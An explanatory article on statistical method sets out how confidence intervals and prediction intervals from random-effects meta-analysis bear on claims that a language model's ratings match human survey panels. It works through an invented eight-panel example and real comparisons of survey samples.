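# Prediction intervals versus confidence intervals for claims that a language model matches human responses

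## What does a claim that a model matches people compare?

Psychologists, survey researchers and AI developers often put the same question to a language model and a sample of people, then compare the answers. Some want to know whether a model can stand in for human participants, and others whether its judgments resemble human ones. In a typical study, researchers ask a model and a sample of people to rate how acceptable an action is on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's ratings average 61 and the people's average 59, so the researchers write that the model matches people.

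A claim that a model matches people could compare the model with the average over all the human samples researchers might have recruited, or with any one such sample. When several samples have answered the same question, researchers can compute a confidence interval for that average and a wider prediction interval for the result of one further sample. Both intervals come from meta-analysis, the methods for pooling the results of separate studies. Both also depend on distinguishing two kinds of variation in human answers, only one of which can be seen in a single survey.

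Published claims are much like the invented one. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared 202 people's ratings of how fair, just, accurate and intelligent a "Person X" was with 210 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a scale with its midpoint at 4, the combined rating averaged 2.49 for the people and 2.76 for the model. The paper called the two sets of ratings comparable. The gap was widest on intelligence, where the people averaged 2.73 and the model 3.14.

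Claims of this sort concern the level of an answer, which is the only issue for the action rated 61 and 59. Many papers instead support the word "human-like" with a correlation, which measures whether the model and the people put items in roughly the same order and spacing. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), reported a correlation of 0.95 between the average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, though they called the finding "just one anecdote". A model that rated every scenario exactly ten points above the human average would still correlate perfectly with it. Matthew Grizzard and his co-workers found a less extreme version of this when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human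 ones in 52 of the 60, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026).

### Where the two numbers come from

A language model usually picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce a 60 on one run and a 62 on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question and average the answers. The spread across runs tends to be small. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports moral ratings of a person who always pays off debts before buying things. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.46, while those from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had one of 0.14. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely words, does not necessarily widen the spread. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language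 models* (2026), a model's answers stayed highly stable as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. The paper concludes that repeated runs give noise around one fixed judgment, whereas a human sample contains real differences in how individuals read the question.

The wording of the prompt matters more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rephrasings of an instruction that kept its meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3, which could have been chance. Repeated runs with one wording can't reveal such a shift, so the usual remedy is to average over wordings as well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) combines answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into one answer. The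 61 is therefore best read as an average over runs and over a chosen set of wordings. Researchers can make it about as precise as their budget allows.

They have less control over the 59. It comes from a panel, meaning one independently recruited human sample that answered the question. (Survey firms use "panel" for the standing pool of registered people from which they draw such samples.) *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used samples of roughly 500 people per task, hired from such a pool in the United States for one task and in Germany for three, and matched to the national population on attributes such as age and gender. Screening also affects who ends up in the sample. The human baseline in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) consists of 480 native speakers, 40 for each language, recruited through the online platform Prolific.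 The researchers replaced 39 participants because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or odd response times. Another team could reasonably choose other cut-offs and would end up with somewhat different people.

### Sampling error and differences between panels

Suppose that 400 people produced the 59 and that their individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, which is a wide but ordinary spread on a 100-point scale. Another 400 people from the same source, recruited in the same way, would not average exactly 59. The chance difference between a panel's observed mean and the average its source would give if recruitment could go on without end is the sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error, the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of respondents:

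$$\text{standard error} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{400}} = 1.25$$

With 1,600 respondents, the error would fall to 0.625. Quadrupling the sample halves the error, so a researcher with enough money can make it as small as she likes.

The money buys a precise estimate of one panel's true mean, but another provider's true mean may be different. Providers recruit differently. *Online panels in social science research* describes firms that find respondents through active recruitment and partnerships and by buying access to competitors' samples. Providers also apply different quotas. A panel balanced on age and gender can still contain too many graduates, and a quota on education would move its average if graduates judge the action more leniently. Attentiveness varies too. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that, of the same three attention checks given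 on four platforms, respondents passed an average of 2.28 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 2.79 on Prolific. People who click without reading pull a mean towards whatever they happen to click. A survey run in the week of a scandal may also reflect a different mood from one run a month later.

Adding respondents would not remove these differences between panels. Two panels of a million people each could still have means of 57 and 62. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) makes the same point about medical trials: even if every trial had infinitely many patients, the results would still vary, because the trials differ in their patients, doses and follow-up. The standard deviation of the panels' true means is called the between-panel heterogeneity, written τ (tau). Its size for human panels has to be estimated from data.

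A study with one panel can report a standard error from the spread among its respondents, but it cannot estimate τ, which requires means from more than one panel. Studies usually check a model against a single set of human data, so they leave τ out without having judged it to be small. Some researchers acknowledge this omission. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise beliefs, computes intervals by resampling the stories its questions are based on, and states that these intervals do not estimate variability across a broader human population. The human share of the uncertainty can be considerable. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions and five human participants, separates three sources of uncertainty in a model's rank among people. It found that the participants contributed about as much as the questions, and that the model's runs contributed less than either.

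### The random-effects model

The standard way to hold the two kinds of variation apart is the random-effects model, in which each panel has its own true mean and all the true means come from one common distribution. In symbols, for panel number *i*:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad e_i \sim N(0, s_i^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is the observed mean, such as 59; $\theta_i$ (theta) is the panel's true mean; $e_i$ is the sampling error; and $s_i$ is the standard error, such as 1.25. The mean of the distribution from which the panels' true means come is μ (mu), and $N$ denotes a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. If the sampling errors are independent of the true means, the variances add, so an observed panel mean varies around μ with variance $\tau^2 + s_i^2$, and adding respondents reduces only $s_i^2$.

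Some object to the phrase "come from one common distribution" because nobody picks panels at random from a list of all possible panels. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes this objection to the medical version of the model, whose originators wrote of "a population of potential studies" without explaining what that population is or why the studies at hand should be treated as a random sample from it. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, had already conceded that no such population exists. They prefer to justify the model by exchangeability, the judgment that the true values may well differ but that nobody could say in advance which will be high and which low.

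That judgment is often reasonable for survey panels, but sometimes it is clearly wrong. It may well hold for six general-population samples from six commercial providers. Adding a class of philosophy students weakens the case, since one might expect in advance that they will rate the action differently. The panels' independence also needs checking, because providers buy access to one another's respondents. Two samples under different brand names may overlap, and would then agree more closely than two separate sources should. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that all the panels share. μ is an average over panels, and people who join panels may differ as a group from the target population, which is the group the claim is about, such as all adults of a country. If every provider's members are unusually comfortable with computers, and such people judge the action more leniently, then μ is off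 and the error does not show up in τ.

Papers often summarise heterogeneity by I², the share of the variance among observed panel means that is due to heterogeneity and not to sampling error. When all panels have the same standard error $s$,

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Analysts often estimate $I^2$ from Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances of the observed means from their weighted average, each divided by its squared standard error. If the $k$ panels differed only through sampling error, Q would be about $k-1$. The estimate is the excess over $k-1$ as a share of Q, $I^2 = (Q-(k-1))/Q$, and analysts set negative results to zero.

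I² is easy to misread as the amount by which panels differ. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, call that reading widespread and incorrect, and point out that I² rises as studies grow even when the true values stay put. A calculation with τ fixed at 2.5 points, a value chosen only for illustration, and the standard deviation of 25 from before shows how strong the effect is:

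| Respondents per panel | Standard error | Standard deviation of observed panel means | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 50% |
| 400 | 1.25 | 2.80 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2.51 | 99% |

The panels disagree by the same amount in every row. If the panels are large enough, I² can be 99% even when the differences are too small to matter. For a claim about a gap of two points on a 100-point scale, the useful figure is τ, which is in points. The estimate of I² also depends on the method. For one set of 13 vaccine trials, Higgins and López-López obtained values from 47% to 94% by varying the formulas for the two variances.

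### Two readings of "matches people"

In these terms, the sentence about the model raises two questions. The first is whether the model's answer, 61, is close to the human average, μ. The second is whether 61 would be an unremarkable result for another human panel.

Both readings occur in practice. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on text tasks and counted a model as different when its score fell outside the confidence interval for human performance, which is a version of the first reading. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether model-written texts lie farther from human texts than two human samples lie from each other. This is closer to the second reading, but both human samples came from the same collection of texts, so the distance between them reflected sampling error and no differences between sources.

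The answers can differ in either direction. Suppose we knew that μ was exactly 59, although in practice it is never known exactly. If τ were 0.5, a model at 61 would be only two points from the human average, which many researchers would accept as close. But that gap is four times τ, and under the normal model a panel's true mean is that far from μ only about once in 16,000 cases. If τ were 5, a model at 66 would miss the average by seven points and still pass easily for a human panel, since about one panel in six has a true mean at least as far from μ. Disagreement among people makes the second test easier to pass, regardless of the model's merits.

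To answer the first question, researchers also have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference from the human average that they will treat as too small to matter, before they see the data. For the second question, they have to say whether they mean the new panel's true mean or its observed mean. The true mean varies around μ with standard deviation τ. The observed mean varies more because it also includes sampling error, which is larger for smaller panels. If τ is 2.5, the standard deviation of the observed mean is 2.80 for a new panel of 400 people and 3.54 for a new panel of 100. A model could therefore look more human simply because researchers compared it with a smaller survey. Higgins and colleagues recommend predicting the true value for most purposes and predicting observed results only when planning an actual study.

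## What do the confidence interval and the prediction interval each contain?

Suppose eight survey providers each ask 400 people the question about the action, and the eight mean ratings are 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 64 and 65. Within every panel, the individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, as before. This invented data set, the eight-panel example, is small enough to work through by hand. It is simpler than real data because the panels have the same size and spread, so they all get the same weight.

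### Estimating μ and τ

The eight means add up to 472, so the estimate of μ is 59.0. Estimating τ takes another step, because the visible spread of the means has sampling error mixed into it. The means lie −7, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 points from 59. The squares of these distances add up to 136, and dividing by 7, one less than the number of panels, gives a variance of 19.43. Each panel has a standard error of 1.25, so sampling error alone would produce a variance of 1.25² = 1.56. The rest is heterogeneity:

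$$\hat\tau^2 = 19.43 - 1.56 = 17.87, \qquad \hat\tau = 4.23$$

The hats mark estimates. I² is 17.87 / 19.43 = 0.92, so nearly all of the disagreement among these panels comes from differences between their sources. Cochran's Q is 87, compared with the roughly 7 expected from sampling error alone.

When panels differ in size, this simple subtraction is not enough. Analysts estimate τ² with one of several procedures, the best known being the DerSimonian–Laird method and restricted maximum likelihood, and weight each panel by $1/(s_i^2 + \hat\tau^2)$. For eight equally precise panels, both methods give 17.87.

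### The confidence interval

The average of eight panels would itself come out differently with eight other panels. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the observed means divided by the square root of their number:

$$SE(\hat\mu) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\tau^2 + s^2}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.43}{8}} = 1.56$$

(That this figure equals the sampling variance of 1.56 above is a coincidence.) The 95% confidence interval extends a little more than two standard errors to either side:

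$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\, SE(\hat\mu) = 59.0 \pm 2.365 \times 1.56 = 55.3 \text{ to } 62.7$$

The multiplier comes from the t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the 1.96 we would use if we knew the true spread of the panels, because eight means give only a rough estimate of that spread. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, recommends the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method whenever a meta-analysis has more than two studies and an estimated τ² above zero. With equal panels, that method reduces to the formula above.

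More respondents per panel would barely reduce this uncertainty. If each panel had a million people and the true means varied as much as estimated, the interval would still run from about 55.5 to 62.5. Researchers would need to recruit more panels to narrow it appreciably.

The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with eight newly chosen providers and 400 new respondents at each, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain μ. This rate is called the coverage. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that it holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

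Before the data come in, the procedure has a 95% chance of producing a confidence interval that contains μ. Afterwards the interval is fixed, and either contains μ or does not. People often conclude instead that there is a 95% probability that μ lies between 55.3 and 62.7, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the fundamental confidence fallacy. A researcher who wants a probability for this particular interval can use Bayesian statistics, which requires stating beforehand which values of μ and τ are plausible.

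Treating the confidence interval as the range in which 95% of panels fall is another misreading, and it matters more for claims about matching people. *Prediction Interval*, a paper on judging replications, describes the same mistake in researchers who expect 95% of replication results to fall inside the original study's interval, which has been called the confidence-level misconception. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists it among the false interpretations that authors and reviewers should avoid. Experience seems to offer little protection against misreading confidence intervals in general. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that misunderstandings were common in every group studied, including people with long experience.

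The eight-panel example shows how wrong this reading can be. Only four of the eight observed means (57, 58, 60 and 61) lie between 55.3 and 62.7. If μ were exactly 59 and τ exactly 4.23, the interval would contain about 62% of panels' true means. The same can happen with real data. In *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) pooled eight trials of amantadine, a drug against influenza. They measured its effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect and lower values mean fewer cases. The average odds ratio was 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53, and only four of the eight trials had results inside it. Guddat and colleagues say it would be incorrect to expect a new study's effect to fall in that range with 95% confidence.

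The reading fails even without heterogeneity. According to *On variation and uncertainty*, when two samples come from the same population, the second sample's mean falls inside the first sample's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time, because both means carry sampling error. Heterogeneity lowers that rate much further. A single panel of 400 has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.45 points on either side of its mean. With τ at 4.23, the observed mean of a panel from another provider would fall inside that interval about 31% of the time.

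A reader also can't tell how much the panels vary from the width of the confidence interval alone, because the width depends on the number of panels too. Higgins and colleagues showed this with two data sets that had the same estimated average and standard error. One held eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, with no detectable heterogeneity. They constructed the other from 80 studies with wildly different results. Similarly, the average of 80 panels whose means had a standard deviation of 13.9 points would have a standard error of 1.56, the same as in the eight-panel example, although the spread would be over three times as large.

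### All 3,200 respondents as one sample

A researcher might instead merge the eight data files and treat the 3,200 people as one sample. The standard error then falls to 25/√3200 = 0.44, and the confidence interval runs from 58.1 to 59.9. None of the eight panels has an observed mean in that range.

The calculation is legitimate for a claim about only these eight sources, because it gives the precision of their average. As an interval for μ, it is far too narrow. If the panels' true means vary as much as the estimate suggests, intervals computed this way would contain μ only about 42% of the time. Higgins and colleagues advise against the equivalent calculation in meta-analysis, which assumes that every study has the same true value. Riley and colleagues examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had made this assumption, and 26 of them had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity.

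### The prediction interval

Meta-analysts had looked for ways to show the spread of true values before 2009. Guddat and colleagues mention a "heterogeneity interval" proposed at a conference in 2006 and, as a predecessor, the "credibility interval" of psychometric meta-analysis. The prediction interval now in common use comes from Higgins and colleagues, who argued that a prediction for a new study is often the most relevant result of a random-effects meta-analysis because people review research to apply it elsewhere.

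Their derivation is short. A new panel's true mean, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, can miss the estimated average for two reasons. The panel's source differs from μ, with variance τ², and the estimate of μ is itself off, with variance $SE(\hat\mu)^2$. The new panel has no connection with the errors in the old ones, so the variances add:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\mu \sim N\!\left(0,\ \tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2\right)$$

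With a known τ, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 times the square root of that sum to each side. Since τ is only an estimate, Higgins and colleagues replaced 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.447 for eight panels:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2} = 59.0 \pm 2.447\sqrt{17.87 + 2.43} = 48.0 \text{ to } 70.0$$

All eight observed means lie inside the prediction interval. As researchers add panels, $SE(\hat\mu)^2$ shrinks towards zero and the confidence interval narrows with it. The prediction interval also depends on τ², which adding panels doesn't reduce, so it doesn't shrink to a point.

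The choice of $k-2$ is a convention. Earlier statisticians had proposed $k-4$, $k-2$ and $k-1$ for the related problem of estimating the average. Higgins and colleagues chose $k-2$ as a compromise that works with as few as three studies and subtracts one more degree of freedom than usual because nobody observes the true values directly. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification, and the widely used software package metafor uses the normal distribution by default. For the eight-panel example, $k-1$ would give an interval of 48.3 to 69.7, and the normal distribution would give 50.2 to 67.8.

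Such differences can change a conclusion. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) recomputed a set of seven trials of an antidepressant. The prediction interval included the value for no effect when they used a t-distribution but excluded it when they used the normal. The formula also has a more basic weakness, whichever multiplier is used. Noma and Schwarzer (2026) point out in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* that it does not fully account for the uncertainty about τ, which is large when there are few studies.

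The prediction interval also depends more than the confidence interval on the assumption that the panels' true means are normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, an average over many panels is approximately normal whatever the distribution of their true means, but the theorem doesn't apply to a single new panel. Higgins and colleagues note that, with no assumption about the distribution's shape, one can say only that at least 95% of true values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For the eight-panel example, that range would be roughly 40 to 78, even if the estimates of μ and τ were exactly right. They call such intervals impractically wide.

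### Calls to report it routinely

Two papers in medical journals argued for making the prediction interval standard. Riley and colleagues (2011) compared it with the reference ranges that doctors already use. A midwife compares a baby's birthweight with the average and also with the usual range among babies, and a prediction interval gives a similar range for the results of studies. They constructed two sets of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug with the same average effect, −0.33, and the same confidence interval, −0.48 to −0.18. The trials in one set agreed with each other, but those in the other varied so much that the prediction interval ran from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug might do nothing in some settings. Riley and colleagues also looked at 44 Cochrane reviews with a random-effects analysis and found that none correctly described the pooled result as an average of differing effects.

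*Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined how often the distinction would matter. It used one meta-analysis from each eligible review in Cochrane's database for 2009 to 2013, 3,263 in all. The average effect was statistically significant in 920, and 479 of those showed some heterogeneity. In 347 of the 479 (72.4%), the 95% prediction interval included a null effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 97 of the 479 (20.3%), it included an opposite effect as large as the average one. Among the 206 meta-analyses with an I² above 60%, only five had a prediction interval that excluded a null effect.

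Mátrai and colleagues find these counts unsurprising. The database's meta-analyses had a median of four studies, and prediction intervals from so few studies are usually wider than they need to be. This is probably part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share was no lower among meta-analyses with more than six studies (74.1%) than among those with six or fewer (69.1%). However, larger meta-analyses can also detect smaller effects, and an interval around a small effect is more likely to include zero, so the comparison is not conclusive.

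Practice has changed slowly. According to Cochrane's *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, RevMan, its software for writing reviews, offered only the DerSimonian–Laird method until 2024. The new methods include prediction intervals, which authors can choose to report, though Cochrane advises caution when there are few studies.

Almost all of this work concerns treatment effects, which are usually compared with zero. To test a claim that a model matches people, the comparison is with the model's answer instead, and IntHout and colleagues say that any meaningful threshold can replace zero. The method works for levels as well as effects. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is among patients, computed prediction intervals for a percentage and did not pool studies where the interval was wider than 10%. It approximated the interval as the average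 plus or minus 2τ on a transformed scale. Without the transformation, the same approximation would give 50.5 to 67.5 for the eight panels, which is narrower than the Higgins interval because it does not account for errors in the estimates of μ and τ.

### What the 95% means for a new panel

The coverage of a prediction interval also refers to repetitions, but each repetition has an extra step. Researchers recruit eight panels, compute the interval, then draw one further panel and check whether its true mean falls inside. They start again with eight new panels and a new ninth. If the method works as intended, the ninth panel's true mean falls inside in 95% of the repetitions. (In practice nobody can observe a true mean, so statisticians carry out this check by simulation.)

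The 95% is an average over the intervals from all possible sets of eight panels. An interval is too narrow when its eight panels happen to agree closely and too wide when they happen to scatter. Mátrai and colleagues warn against concluding that 95% of all future panels will have true means between 48.0 and 70.0. If μ is 59 and τ is 4.23, that interval contains about 99% of panels' true means. If τ is instead 7, which is compatible with these eight means, it contains about 88%.

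Even advocates of the prediction interval have made this mistake. Riley and colleagues computed a prediction interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for the effect of antidepressants on pain in fibromyalgia, a chronic pain disorder, and took it to show that the drugs would help in at least 95% of individual settings. That claim needs a tolerance interval, which contains at least a chosen share of the distribution with a chosen level of confidence. Mátrai and colleagues describe the tolerance interval as more ambitious than the prediction interval, and it is wider. For the observed means of panels of 400, a tolerance interval for 95% of panels at 95% confidence would run from about 43 to 75.

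All of these statements assume that the new panel is exchangeable with the old ones.

### A new panel's true mean or its observed mean

The Higgins formula predicts a true mean, but a team that is about to run a ninth survey will see only an observed one. For panels of equal size there is a textbook formula for this case, which treats the eight observed means as eight draws from a normal distribution and predicts the ninth draw. With $S$ for their standard deviation, 4.41, and $\bar y$ for their average:

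$$\bar y \pm t_{k-1}\, S\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{k}} = 59.0 \pm 2.365 \times 4.41 \times 1.061 = 47.9 \text{ to } 70.1$$

This calculation doesn't require an estimate of τ, because the standard deviation of the observed means already includes both heterogeneity and sampling error, and both will also affect the ninth observed mean. The t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom is therefore exact under the random-effects model with equal panels, whereas the Higgins formula is an approximation.

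The two prediction intervals are almost the same, partly by coincidence. Sampling error widens the interval for the observed mean, but its smaller multiplier narrows it. With 7 degrees of freedom in both formulas, the interval would be 48.3 to 69.7 for the true mean and 47.9 to 70.1 for the observed mean. The gap is still small because the sampling variance with 400 respondents is 1.56, compared with a heterogeneity variance of 17.87. If τ were only 0.5, the standard deviation of panels' observed means would be 1.35, nearly three times the 0.5 for their true means.

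The textbook formula applies only to a new panel with the same standard error as the old ones. For a panel of any other size, one adds the new panel's sampling variance to the sum under the square root in the Higgins formula. A panel of 100 has a sampling variance of 6.25, and with 7 degrees of freedom the interval for its observed mean runs from 46.8 to 71.2.

An interval for the observed mean is useful for checking whether a replication's result is surprisingly far from those of earlier surveys, which is the use *Prediction Interval* addresses. A language model's answer, averaged over many runs, has almost no sampling error, so it is closer to a panel's true mean in kind than to its observed mean.

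### Three models against the four intervals

Suppose that three language models answer the same question, each over many runs. Model A averages 61, model B 66 and model C 73.

| Interval | Range | What it is for | Observed panel means inside | Models inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,200 people as one sample | 58.1 to 59.9 | The average over these eight sources only | 0 of 8 | None |
| Confidence interval | 55.3 to 62.7 | The average over panels, μ | 4 of 8 | A |
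| Prediction interval, true mean | 48.0 to 70.0 | The true mean of one new panel | 8 of 8 | A, B |
| Prediction interval, observed mean | 47.9 to 70.1 | The observed mean of one new panel of 400 | 8 of 8 | A, B |

Model A's score is two points above the human average. It is inside both the confidence interval and the prediction interval but outside the interval from the merged data. A researcher who pooled all 3,200 respondents would therefore report a statistically significant difference between model A and people, even though one of the eight human panels also averaged 61.

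Model C's answer is outside both intervals. It is 14 points above the human average, eight above the highest panel and three above the upper limit of the prediction interval for a true mean. It would still be outside the prediction interval if the analyst had used $k-1$ degrees of freedom or the normal distribution.

Model B, at 66, is higher than any of the eight panels and more than three points above the top of the confidence interval, so the data are evidence against a human average of 66. But 66 is also four points below the top of the prediction interval, so a ninth panel with a true mean of 66 would not be very surprising. Whether B "matches people" therefore depends on whether the claim is about the human average or about a new panel.

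## How much wider is the prediction interval when human panels differ as they do in practice?

Model B's answer, 66, falls outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. How much wider the prediction interval is depends on how many panels there are and how much they differ. We can calculate the effect of each on the widths with simple algebra, and several large comparisons of survey providers show how much real panels differ.

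### The ratio of the two widths

Suppose that $k$ panels have the same number of respondents and that both intervals use the same t value. With $SE$ for the standard error of the estimated average, dividing the width of the prediction interval for a new panel's true mean by the width of the confidence interval gives

$$\frac{t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}}{t\,SE} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{SE^2}} = \sqrt{1 + k\,I^2}$$

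The last step uses $SE^2 = (\tau^2 + s^2)/k$. It follows that $\tau^2/SE^2$ is $k$ times $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s^2)$, and that fraction is I².

A new panel's observed mean varies around μ with variance $\tau^2 + s^2$, which equals $k \times SE^2$. Adding $SE^2$ for the uncertainty about the average gives $(k+1) \times SE^2$, so the ratio for an observed mean is exactly $\sqrt{k+1}$, whatever τ is.

| Panels | True mean, I² = 0 | True mean, I² = 0.5 | True mean, I² = 0.9 | Observed mean, any I² |
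|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.87 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.45 | 3.16 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.32 | 4.36 | 4.58 |

When I² is zero, all panels have the same true mean, μ, so the interval for a new panel's true mean is the same as the interval for μ. The new panel's observed mean would still vary through sampling error, so the last column never falls to 1.

In the eight-panel example, I² is 0.92 and the formula gives a ratio of 2.89. The ratio of the printed intervals is slightly higher, at 2.99, because the Higgins interval takes its t value from $k-2$ degrees of freedom. This adds about 15% to the ratio with five panels and 2% with ten.

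The ratio of the prediction interval's width to the confidence interval's grows with the number of panels because the confidence interval narrows faster. If τ stays at 4.23, the confidence interval extends 3.7 points on either side with eight panels, 2.1 with 20 and 1.0 with 80. The prediction interval extends 11.0, 9.1 and 8.5 points for the same numbers of panels. As the number of panels increases without limit, the confidence interval shrinks toward zero and the prediction interval toward 8.3 points on either side, which is 1.96 times τ.

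Heterogeneity widens both intervals. If the eight panels had no heterogeneity, each interval would extend about one point to either side. With τ at 4.23, the confidence interval is three and a half times as wide, and the prediction interval is about ten times as wide.

The prediction interval is nearly 13 times as wide as the interval for the merged data files, which leaves out heterogeneity altogether.

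### Why large surveys have a high I²

Large surveys can easily reach an I² of 0.9 without unusual disagreement between panels. On the question about the action, even a τ of 2.5 points, a tenth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, gives an I² of 0.80 with 400 respondents per panel, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 5,000. For eight panels, the corresponding width ratios are 2.72, 2.88 and 2.97, and they can't exceed 3 however large the panels become.

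An I² below one half is unlikely with large samples. With 1,000 respondents per panel, it requires the panels' true means to have a standard deviation below 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. Unless providers agree that closely, researchers who pool large surveys can expect a prediction interval not much less than $\sqrt{k+1}$ times as wide as the confidence interval. The width of each interval in points depends on τ, so researchers can't judge from the ratio alone whether either is wide.

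### Six samples and the 2020 election

Estimating τ requires data from several providers that asked the same question at about the same time. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each in June and July 2021. Three samples came from probability-based panels, which invite people at randomly drawn home addresses to join. The other three came from opt-in sources, where people sign themselves up, for instance through advertisements or websites that reward them for taking surveys. Mercer and Lau weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and official records.

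One benchmark was turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which was 66.2% of eligible voters. In the probability panels, 75.1%, 73.8% and 74.4% reported having voted, which is eight or nine points too high. The opt-in samples were closer, at 65.6%, 65.8% and 69.2%. Mercer and Lau attribute the probability panels' error to an excess of politically and civically engaged members, which remained after weighting for voter registration and volunteering.

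The six results average 70.7% and have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A simple random sample of 5,000 would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. Weighting increases this, but probably not beyond one point. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a τ of about 4.3 points and an I² of 0.98. The confidence interval for the average over panels runs from 66.1% to 75.2%, and the prediction interval for a new panel's true mean runs from 57.7% to 83.6%. Treating all the respondents as one simple random sample would give a confidence interval of about 70.1% to 71.2%. None of the six results falls inside it, and the prediction interval is roughly 25 times as wide.

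However, the random-effects model fits these six samples poorly. They form two groups, and no sample is within a point of their common average. The three probability panels differ from one another by at most 1.3 points, about what sampling error would produce. Anyone who knew that such panels attract engaged citizens could have guessed which samples would be high, so the six are not exchangeable. The τ of 4.3 mostly measures the difference between two ways of recruiting people. It would be reasonable to use if the next sample's recruitment method were unknown, but it is far too large if the next sample will be another probability panel.

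### How much panels differ on other questions

Turnout might be an unusual item, but Mercer and Lau list the errors of all six samples on all 28 benchmarks, so τ can be estimated for each benchmark. These estimates use each benchmark's largest listed answer category and treat the samples as simple random samples. The median τ is about 3.5 percentage points. The values range from about half a point for Joe Biden's share of the vote to 7.7 points for the share of adults who had a job that the pandemic had not affected in the previous four weeks.

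The median τ is about 1.5 points among the three probability panels alone and about 1.9 among the three opt-in samples. An estimate from three panels is rough and is more often too low than too high, but these figures suggest that panels recruited the same way usually differ from each other much less than panels in a mixture of both kinds do.

Randomly recruited panels can still differ on some questions. The share of adults who had never vaped was 79.8% in one probability panel and 70.7% in another, although both had recruited members by post and were weighted in the same way.

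Careless respondents account for part of the difference between the two kinds of sample. In the opt-in samples, an average of 8% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% in the probability panels. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents reported receiving three or four kinds of government benefit in the previous year, although only 0.1% of American adults do. Such answers raise every estimate that depends on a "yes". Estimates of the share of households receiving food stamps, for instance, were 11 to 19 points too high in the opt-in samples and 3 to 8 points too high in the probability panels.

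We can apply these results to a rating scale by expressing τ as a fraction of the standard deviation of individual answers. For a yes-or-no question scored 0 or 100, that standard deviation is close to 50 points when opinion is evenly divided and smaller when it is not. As a fraction of this standard deviation, the median τ across the six samples is about 0.075, and half of the 28 items lie between 0.06 and 0.11. On a 100-point rating with a standard deviation of 25, the median τ would be 1.9 points.

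By that measure, the panels in the eight-panel example disagree more than most real ones. Their τ of 4.23 points equals 0.17 standard deviations, and only one of the 28 items, receipt of compensation for a work injury, has a higher value. The example still shows how the intervals work, but a τ of two or three points would be more typical.

This conversion may not hold for moral ratings, because most of the benchmarks concern facts about people's lives, such as whether they own a car or have health insurance. The samples were also large, targeted the same national population and had the same elaborate weighting. That weighting may have removed differences that would remain in the unweighted answers researchers often use to compare a model with people.

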